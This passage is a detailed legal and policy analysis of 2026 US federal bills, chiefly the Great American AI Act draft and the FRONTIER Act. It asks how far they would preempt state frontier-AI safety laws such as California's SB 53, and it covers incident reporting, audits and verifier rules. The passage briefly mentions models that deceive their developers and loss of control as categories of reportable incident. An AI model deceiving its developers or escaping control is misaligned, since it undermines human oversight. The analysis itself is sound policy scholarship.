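The proposal singled out a Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The replacement act mostly requires notices and human review, which don't alter what a model produces, so the theory now applies to much less of Colorado's law. The FTC may have targeted the repealed law to deter other states from copying it.

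The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026. Even in final form, it would have little bearing on frontier-model laws, because they do not require a developer to change a truthful answer. Section 5 and SB 53 both give developers a reason to keep their safety promises. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, and the FTC could treat a company's false promises about safety as deceptive under Section 5.

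## The first federal bills to replace state frontier laws, March to June 2026

The 2025 moratorium and the December order both targeted state AI laws in general. Three proposals published between March and June 2026 focused mainly on the companies that build AI models, and two of them paired preemption with federal duties.

The narrower ban, on state rules for building models, would most affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave in place many of the rules that supporters of preemption had mostly complained about, which govern how companies use AI in hiring, lending and housing.

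### The White House framework of 20 March

The December order had told the President's advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress, and the White House published it on 20 March. In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It wanted to stop states from doing three things:

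- regulating AI development, "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications";
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it;
- penalising developers when a third party uses their models to break the law.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI. None of these exceptions would protect California's SB 53, which applies only to AI developers.

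The framework does not define "development", but any ordinary definition would include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, which is much of what SB 53 makes developers describe. The ban on penalties for other people's crimes would matter less, because SB 53 penalises a developer for its own failure to publish, report or follow its own safety framework, even if the worry behind the law is that a customer might build a weapon. The ban would have applied much more directly to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

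The White House offered no federal rule on catastrophic risk in exchange. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. This would not require anything of developers. The White House also opposed any new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress had enacted this part of the framework as written, a developer that lost control of a model would have had no AI-specific duty to tell any government.

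Congress has power over interstate commerce, so the claim that AI development is inherently interstate is a reasonable argument for Congress to act. The claim supports a federal safety rule at least as well as it supports having no rule.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act two days before the White House framework. She contrasted federal standards with "AI amnesty" in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was consistent with her reason for opposing the moratorium. The draft is nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

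Her preemption clause targeted frontier-model laws. The National Law Review, describing the proposal shortly before the full draft appeared, reported that it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a description that closely fits SB 53. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* concluded that the draft's savings clause could spare generally applicable state laws on consumer protection, bias audits and transparency. The Republican bill might therefore have left many state bias rules in place while displacing the laws on catastrophic risk, even though the complaint in 2025 had been about "woke" state rules.

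In return, Blackburn's draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users and add a further risk-based framework, MeriTalk reported. The R Street Institute, which had supported the 2025 compromise on a moratorium, thought the draft went much too far. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* criticised the bill for even raising the possibility of nationalising AI laboratories, and called the White House framework a better starting point.

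### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most detailed of the three proposals, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted to collect comments before introducing a bill. Two more House members from each party joined them.

Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill. Bullock describes the bill as a true compromise that "everyone hates".

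In a substantial compromise, Obernolte accepted binding duties on frontier developers, and Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws about model development. The duties follow the state laws closely, and Bullock found some passages copied almost word for word from SB 53. The table shows the main differences, based on his article and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | State frontier-model laws | Great American AI Act draft |
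|---|---|---|
| Who must publish transparency reports | Frontier developers of any size | Those with over $50 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same, but the Commerce Department can set a minimum quality |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Incidents in which nobody is harmed | Mostly excluded | Included |
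| A model deceiving its developer | Included | Left out |
| Independent audit | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| Staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law | Protected in California | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |

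The draft's incident rules are probably stronger than SB 53's in the most important respect, because its definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it had nothing to report after the attack on Hugging Face.

The audits also go well beyond those in Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. The auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer had kept its promises. Bullock worries that under the Illinois law, auditors will compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible, and thinks federal licensing could prevent this.

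Bullock makes a similar point about frameworks. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one, but the Commerce Department could if it wanted to. He doubts that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would make this a priority. He also notes that the draft does not make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate.

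The draft's ban on state laws and its framework, reporting and audit duties would all expire three years after enactment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027 and not renewed or replaced it, those duties would have ended in January 2030. California could presumably then have resumed enforcing SB 53, if it had kept the law.

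### What the three-year bar would cover

Section 121 of the draft would bar states from establishing, continuing or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment". The definition lists setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release.

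The draft exempts generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. The last exemption expressly includes laws on offering or using products built on a model, so a state could still require a landlord to tell applicants that a program had scored them.

"Specifically regulating" is narrower than the 2025 moratorium's "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating." But the word "any" extends the clause to developers of all models, while the federal duties offered in exchange apply only to frontier developers. A state rule on how companies train small models would be preempted with no federal rule to replace it.

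Commentators disagree about how many laws this would affect. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly preempt California's training-data law (AB 2013), parts of a Texas AI statute and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock by a supporter of federal leadership on AI, calls the clause "extremely narrow" and accuses him of overlooking the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of learned parameters or weights, and treats applications built on it separately. Most state laws regulate those applications, and the reply argues that most companies building applications never train a model.

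The objection succeeds against much of what Bullock says about Texas, whose attorney general can't seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. But the draft's definition of a model has no minimum size, so the software firm that sells a tenant-scoring program would be a model developer if it trained the scoring model itself on old rental records. Colorado's new act would require the firm to document that training data. Trahan's office accepts that AB 2013, which also requires companies to describe training data, regulates development. By the same reasoning, the firm could probably escape that part of Colorado's act, though the landlord would still have to notify applicants.

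### "Federalized" or "preempted"

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It listed AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated content, as laws the draft would "preempt".

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the bill makes no such distinction. Section 121 is headed "Federalization", but it is the only clause that displaces state laws on model development, and even the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office uses the word "preempts" for its effect. To the extent that the clause covers SB 53, California could not enforce that law, just as it could not enforce AB 2013.

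The difference is that most of SB 53's duties would reappear in federal law. Small developers would no longer have to summarise their training data, and voluntary federal standards would replace the watermarking rule. "Federalized" therefore fairly describes what would happen to the policy behind SB 53, but it obscures the state's loss of power. California could not shorten the reporting deadline or require reports of models that deceive their developers, which the federal definition leaves out.

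Trahan's office also said that state attorneys general would "retain" authority to enforce the standards, but they would lose the power to enforce their own states' statutes and gain a new power to enforce a federal one. DLA Piper says they could use that new power only in certain circumstances.

The clause may also displace too little, leaving parts of the three laws in force. An incident involving a model already on the market is hard to describe as development, so New York could argue that its 72-hour rule survives for such incidents. A developer would then have to send separate reports to New York and CAISI, the kind of duplication the sponsors wanted to end. California could make the same argument for its transparency reports, since developers publish them on release.

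The duty to write a framework is much more likely to be preempted, because it largely concerns testing and the decision to release, both of which the draft counts as development. The sponsors evidently meant to replace all three statutes entirely. But a court would start from the text and give little weight to an office's list of questions and answers that went beyond it. Naming the statutes in the bill would have removed the doubt about whether it replaces them in full.

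### A hard case: a chatbot that must refuse

The draft plainly bars a state from requiring developers to train their models, before release, to refuse requests for usable instructions for making a nerve agent, because choosing training objectives is part of development. The state could instead forbid companies to offer the public any chatbot that gives such instructions. That would be a law on offering a product, which the draft lets states keep.

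A company might still have to change how it trains the model to comply. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of organisations used a very similar example and wrote that "the only road to compliance runs straight through development." On this view, a company could recast almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about its training.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from animals handled in violation of its slaughterhouse rules. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a way of regulating slaughterhouses and held that federal law preempted both the rules and the ban. Bullock thinks a state AI law would probably be preempted too if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop AI.

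His critic doubts that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development, and adds that companies seldom face that choice. A chatbot operator can filter the chatbot's answers, give the model standing instructions, or have a second program check each request. Idaho's chatbot law, one of Bullock's uncertain cases, requires disclosures and procedures for users who mention suicide, and an operator can provide both without retraining the model.

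Whether the nerve-agent law is preempted may depend on how the company distributes its model. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can block dangerous answers there, so it can comply without changing the training, and the law probably survives. A company that publishes the model's weights can't rely on filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. Its only real safeguard is in the training, so it has a much stronger claim that the state is regulating development. The same provision could therefore be valid against the first company but preempted for the second, even though the second company's models would be harder to recall.

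The sponsors' list of affected laws supports Bullock's wider reading. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their AI generates. This seems to regulate a product already in use, yet Trahan's office says the draft would preempt part of it.

It is even harder to tell whether the draft would preempt a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act. The draft preserves state laws governing deployment, but it defines development to include "deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's old ban regulated both development and deployment, and the draft doesn't make clear which category a judge should apply.

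Updates after release make it even harder to separate a model's development from its use. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers keep fine-tuning frontier systems once they are in use. If a state ordered a company to retrain a chatbot that had already caused harm, the company could argue that the retrained version was a new model, still in development.

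### Objections from supporters of state laws

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption days before Trahan released the draft. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argued that only developers have the training data and records that show why a model caused harm, so a state that can't regulate development can't get that evidence. For this reason, ARI called SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 "development-level laws by necessity." ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

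The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, was less hostile to the rest of the draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The group also signed the coalition letter sent to congressional leaders on 18 June. By the Consumer Federation of America's count, over 130 organizations supported the letter.

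The letter's most practical argument is that litigation costs might lead an attorney general with a small budget to drop a sound case once an AI company claimed that the state law regulated development. That fear is reasonable because "specifically regulating" is a new phrase, which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption statute. Several years of appeals could use up most of a three-year ban.

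On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a separate letter opposing the proposed moratorium on AI regulation, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the group. The signatories included Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, and Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed in February.

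In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the legislators complained that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The complaint is wrong about frontier-model laws, because the draft would largely copy their main duties. It is fair about the subjects the legislators discussed, such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, for which the draft has no comparable rules. The legislators did not mention SB 53 or the danger that a model could cause mass casualties.

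House Democrats came out against the draft within hours. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The draft incorporated two of Lieu's own bills and one of Foushee's, so they presumably objected to the bargain as a whole.

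Bullock shared the worry about state power but thought much more highly of the federal provisions. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative" as written. His main concern was losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous. SB 53 was meant as a foundation, and the draft would stop states from building on it.

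### Objections from the other side

Industry groups objected mainly to the duties. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, criticised the "aggressive auditing regime" and said the data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. The White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

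The draft also preempted less than the White House had requested in March. It did not stop states from burdening the use of AI, and it did not preempt product-liability claims, even where a third party had misused a model. A Republican who wanted the whole March framework would have had to accept audits and daily fines in return for about a third of the limits on states, a poor trade for someone who mainly objects to a law like Colorado's.

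### The sponsors' replies

Obernolte and Trahan made their case in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They praised the states' "serious work" but argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. This is a better argument for a national minimum than for a ban on stricter state rules, since a minimum would also protect people in every zip code. They based their case for the ban on the burden of making developers "navigate dozens of different legal regimes".

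Trahan's office responded to criticism that the draft would take power away from the states by saying that attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and receive confidential reports. It compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is only partly apt, because that act generally lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power stations, while the draft would not let them set stricter rules on model development. The office also stressed that generally applicable civil rights, labour, privacy and copyright laws would remain in force, and that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the issue.

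Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, defended it against both groups of critics. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), she warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China and said states could still protect children.

Trahan's office told Bullock that it might strengthen the bill's whistleblower protections and audit enforcement. Bullock suggested also limiting preemption to state laws on subjects the federal duties covered, and predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the June text to get out of committee or through the House.

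## The FRONTIER Act and the turn towards a federal floor, July to December 2026

Seven weeks after publishing their June draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a revised bill of 74 pages, down from 269. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, kept the draft's duties for frontier developers and tightened several of them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists an introduction date of 23 July and six sponsors, three from each party.

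The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of any AI model. The July bill's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but never expires. Like Senator Blackburn's draft in March, it targets the frontier-model laws.

### Federal duties by size of developer

The bill divides companies into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
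|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside compliance auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
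| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test covers different companies from California's SB 53, which uses only a revenue threshold of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would need a framework under the bill but not in California. The reverse is true of a software company that earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years.

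The July bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Stolen model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. The bill also covers models that deceive their developers, which the June draft left out, and shortens that draft's 15-day reporting deadline.

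The FRONTIER Act's penalties apply to frontier developers of every size and can reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. If the Midas Project's complaint about omissions from three OpenAI system cards succeeded, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million under SB 53. If the FRONTIER Act had applied and each omission had lasted 30 days, the maximum would have been $90 million.

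A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports and set minimum requirements for frameworks, a power that California lacks.

### Verifiers and emergency orders

The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, checks whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. To meet that standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

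That standard could be permissive. If a verifier treated it as an expected-value calculation, a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh deaths against economic gains.

The verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has a week to judge whether that is enough. The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the fixes, but it leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

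A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives the verifier some reason to be strict. But it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if there is a new finding.

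An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit on federal officials wouldn't apply to states, whose powers Section 9 covers.

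### What Section 9 removes and what it spares

Section 9 forbids states and local governments to "adopt or enforce" any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three covered areas:

- *Transparency* means a developer's disclosure, to a state or anyone else, of how it manages catastrophic risks or how its models performed in tests for them. It also includes facts about a model's capabilities, training or deployment if the disclosure relates to those risks.
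- *Outside auditing* means assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer. It includes requirements to register or obtain approval in connection with a model's development or release.
- *Incident reporting* means a developer's reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", or about other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

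These areas closely match those covered by the state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The match is deliberate, since a summary of the bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples.

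A savings clause protects four kinds of state law. States keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and laws that protect minors from AI, including AI-specific ones. They can set rules for their own purchase and use of AI. They can also regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, for instance through civil rights or privacy law, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

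This is nearly the opposite of what the arguments of 2025 would lead one to expect. Colorado could re-enact almost all of the AI Act it repealed in May, the law that supporters of preemption had cited most. A property company using a tenant-scoring program would again need an impact assessment, and the program's developer would again have to document its training data. Neither duty falls within the first two covered areas, because neither concerns catastrophic risk, and neither is an incident report. California could also keep its training-data law, AB 2013, which Trahan's office had expected the June draft to preempt.

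The frontier-model laws would fare much worse under Section 9. Illinois would lose its annual audit requirement, and New York would probably lose its registration requirement. Under a bill like the one the White House opposed in Utah, the state could require a developer to publish a child-protection plan but not a plan for preventing catastrophes. A legislator who wanted preemption mainly to stop rules against algorithmic discrimination would gain almost nothing.

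California's November lawsuit against OpenAI would probably continue, since it rests on general unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. But the state could have difficulty using a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair-competition claim if Section 9 made the provision violated unenforceable.

The clause also does not plainly cover a ban on releasing a dangerous model, since its three areas deal with disclosure, audits and reports. If New York restored the ban it dropped from the RAISE Act, the state could argue that Section 9 did not apply.

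Developers would reply that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and that courts should infer preemption even where the express clause doesn't apply. Congress would have given Commerce the power to stop dangerous models and told verifiers to weigh risks against benefits. A state that blocked a model a verifier had approved would upset that balance. The proviso about duties on developers also suggests that the drafters did not expect states to regulate releases. The developers might well win, but it is odd that the text preempts a reporting duty more clearly than an outright ban.

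### SB 53 under Section 9, duty by duty

The table assumes that Section 9 applies to state laws already in force, which is itself open to dispute.

| SB 53 duty | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Barred | It discloses how the developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Write and follow the framework | Unclear | Following a policy is not a disclosure, an outside audit or a report |
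| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Barred | It discloses the results of tests for catastrophic risk |
| Publish basic facts, such as supported languages | Unclear | The bar applies only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Barred | The transparency area includes confidential disclosures to a state |
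| Report critical safety incidents | Barred | Incident reporting is a covered area |
| Protect whistleblowers | Spared | The rule protects disclosures by employees, not by the developer |
| Pay civil penalties | Barred wherever the duty behind the penalty is | A penalty enforces the underlying duty |

The duty to *follow* a framework could become important because federal law would already require each large developer to publish its framework on its website. If California could still require developers to follow their frameworks, it could penalise violations without requiring any disclosure of its own. A developer would answer that Section 9 covers obligations "with respect to" a covered area, and that this phrase is broad enough to include carrying out a policy as well as publishing it. The bill's text supports either reading.

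Of SB 53's provisions, whistleblower protection would most clearly survive, and it would matter more than before because the bill has no equivalent. In June the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan had promised to turn the leading state whistleblower laws into "nationwide standards". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the whistleblower section the June draft's "best-thought-out provision" and criticises the sponsors for dropping it. It points out that any member of the public could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but that employees who did so "just can't keep their job afterward".

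In California, SB 53 already protects safety staff who report a serious danger to a federal authority, which would include the Under Secretary. An engineer in New York would have no such protection under the RAISE Act.

California's attorney general would lose most of SB 53's penalties but could opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal act. The federal penalties are higher, and the state could also ask for an injunction, which SB 53 does not allow. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, California's case would have to wait, and it could resume only if the federal case were dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A state that thought the federal government had settled for too little would probably have no further remedy under the act.

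### Does "new" spare the laws already in force?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, California could argue that SB 53's duties were more than a year old and therefore not "new substantive obligations". On this reading, Section 9 would preserve existing state frontier-model duties and block new ones, so New York could keep the RAISE Act but a fourth state could not copy it.

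The wording gives this argument some support. The June draft would have barred states from establishing, continuing or enforcing such laws, but the July bill doesn't mention continuing them. It still uses the word "enforce", which naturally applies to existing laws but could equally apply to laws that states passed later in defiance of the ban.

"New" might instead mean additional to what federal law requires. SB 53 would then be preempted wherever it required more than the FRONTIER Act, regardless of when it was enacted. But this reading could also help the states, because a duty that matched a federal one would not be new. New York could perhaps keep its 72-hour deadline for incidents that the federal act also covered and attach its own penalties, as the Supreme Court has allowed under two other preemption statutes. Developers would object that filing the same report with a second government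 was an additional obligation.

The sponsors evidently wanted to displace the existing laws, since their summary names three that governors had already signed. If Section 9 did not reach those three, it would have almost nothing to displace on the day it took effect. A court would probably find that persuasive, but it would start with the act's text, and a sponsor's summary is weak evidence against the text. The states would have a respectable case, perhaps strong enough to keep the question in court for several years.

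The word "new" could be awkward to apply in Illinois, which enacted its audit requirement in July 2026 but doesn't require the first audits until 2028. Even if "new" referred only to time, the parties could disagree about whether an obligation begins when the governor signs the law or when a company first has to comply. The sponsors could remove the problem by deleting "new" and stating whether the clause applied to earlier laws.

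### Incidents that are not catastrophes

The drafters tied every paragraph in the transparency and auditing areas to catastrophic risk, but they tied only one of the two incident-reporting paragraphs to it. The other covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which refers to any AI model, not just a frontier model. Its examples include a "material failure of a safety mitigation".

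Suppose a state required the developer of a program that reads X-rays to tell the health department whenever one of the program's safety checks failed and a patient was misdiagnosed. This would not be a catastrophic-risk law, but Section 9, read literally, would forbid it because it makes a developer report a safety incident involving an AI model to a state agency. The savings clause might not help, because the law targets an AI developer. A similar reporting law that protected children would be safe, because the bill expressly preserves laws on minors.

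There are good arguments for a narrower reading. The heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting", and the second paragraph begins with "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the incidents in the first paragraph do too. Trahan's office also says the whole clause is about catastrophic risk. But courts tend to assume that drafters who use a word in one paragraph and omit it from another did so on purpose.

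The broader reading could affect the old Colorado act's requirement that developers tell the attorney general when their systems had probably caused discrimination. A developer could argue that this duty is preempted, but it would probably survive because a discriminatory score is not a safety incident in the ordinary sense. A duty to tell an injured patient or a rejected tenant would be less likely to be preempted, because the incident-reporting area covers only reports to governments.

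This problem seems easy to fix. Adding "catastrophic" to the first paragraph would make the text match the sponsors' own description without removing anything they have said they want.

### Public Knowledge's support and ARI's objections

The narrower clause won over at least one opponent of the June draft, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. In June the group had warned that preemption would keep states from adopting even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* publicised the group's analysis of the new bill. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails", and the group now accepted preemption in return for federal rules because states would lose authority only over the subjects those rules addressed.

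Section 9 would still keep states from adopting light-touch transparency rules for catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge evidently thought binding federal rules on the same subject were worth that loss. Bullock had taken a similar position in the June commentary for LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), writing that a comparable bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

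In endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the sponsors' speed, calling seven weeks from draft to bill "astounding" for Congress. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, welcomed "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a release from Jay Obernolte's office, contrasting them with separate rules in fifty states. Uniformity is a more convincing argument for this bill than it was for the 2025 moratorium, because this bill would set a federal standard for everyone to follow.

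ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was more mixed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the sponsors with addressing some of the earlier criticism. His main complaint was that preemption would begin immediately, while the system of licensed verifiers "will take years to set up".

The bill's own deadlines support him. If it became law on 1 January 2027, they would run as follows:

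1. On 1 January 2027, Section 9 takes effect, because the bill sets no later date for it. The duty to publish transparency reports also begins.
2. By 30 June 2027, the Under Secretary must open a channel for incident reports, set minimum requirements for frameworks and write the licensing rules for verifiers.
3. On 1 January 2028, large developers must have published a framework, hired an auditor and registered.
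4. A year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on clients, very large developers must have retained one. If that licence came on 1 January 2028, they would have until the start of 2029.

If Section 9 displaced SB 53's framework rule on the first day, no law would require OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a safety framework for all of 2027. The gap in incident reporting would be shorter but perhaps more dangerous. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights in March 2027, the developer might have no federal channel for reporting the theft, and California could no longer require a report. The developer would have to call the police only if lives were in imminent danger. The sponsors could close both gaps by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty began.

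The federal regime could also start more slowly than the deadlines suggest. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, observes that the bill never mentions CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that would have run most of the June regime. CAISI had just lost Chris Fall and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the post expresses doubt that a new office in the same department would do better. The bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line among the definitions. The fees it charges developers are meant to pay only for the register.

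Carson's second objection was that preemption would have no end date, "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". The June draft's duties and its ban on state laws would both have expired after three years. In the July bill both are permanent, so developers could not wait for the federal rules to expire, and states would have no automatic chance to legislate again.

The federal duties could also become outdated, because the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations might one day be as dangerous as today's largest. Only Congress could extend the federal duties to that model. States might still be able to make its developer disclose the risk, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and this model would be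 too small to qualify. But the developer could dispute this, because Section 9 refers to "an AI model" rather than a frontier model.

ARI also objected that companies would be the first to decide whether a dangerous model was worth releasing. The government could step in only if the risk was imminent. A verifier might find a developer's safeguards inadequate without finding that a catastrophe was close, and the developer could then release the model unless the Under Secretary's rules made the fixes mandatory. SB 53 doesn't stop such a release either, so the objection supports strengthening the federal bill more than it supports keeping the state laws.

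### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, just over two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised that the full text would follow. The main change to preemption was that federal law would become a floor, so states could have laws on the same subjects if those laws were "more protective" than the federal one.

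This removes the states' main objection to the July clause, but makes the meaning of "more protective" very important. Unless the final text assigns the decision to someone else, judges would decide whether a state law is more protective, probably after a developer had sued to block it or raised preemption as a defence. They would have to choose between comparing the state and federal laws duty by duty and comparing them as a whole.

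Congress could instead let the Under Secretary decide. In road safety, the Department of Transportation can already decide that a state's rules for commercial vehicles are unenforceable. In 2018 it used that power against California's meal and rest break rules for lorry drivers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision. An administration that was "categorically opposed" to Utah's transparency bill might use a similar power often. Under a third option, states would certify that their own laws are more protective, and developers could challenge them in court.

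People can also disagree about which rule protects the public better. For example, a state might require a developer to publish more about how it guards its model weights so that outsiders could check the safeguards. The developer would argue that this makes the public less safe because thieves could study them too.

Two examples show how the floor might work, assuming that the federal duties stayed as they were in July.

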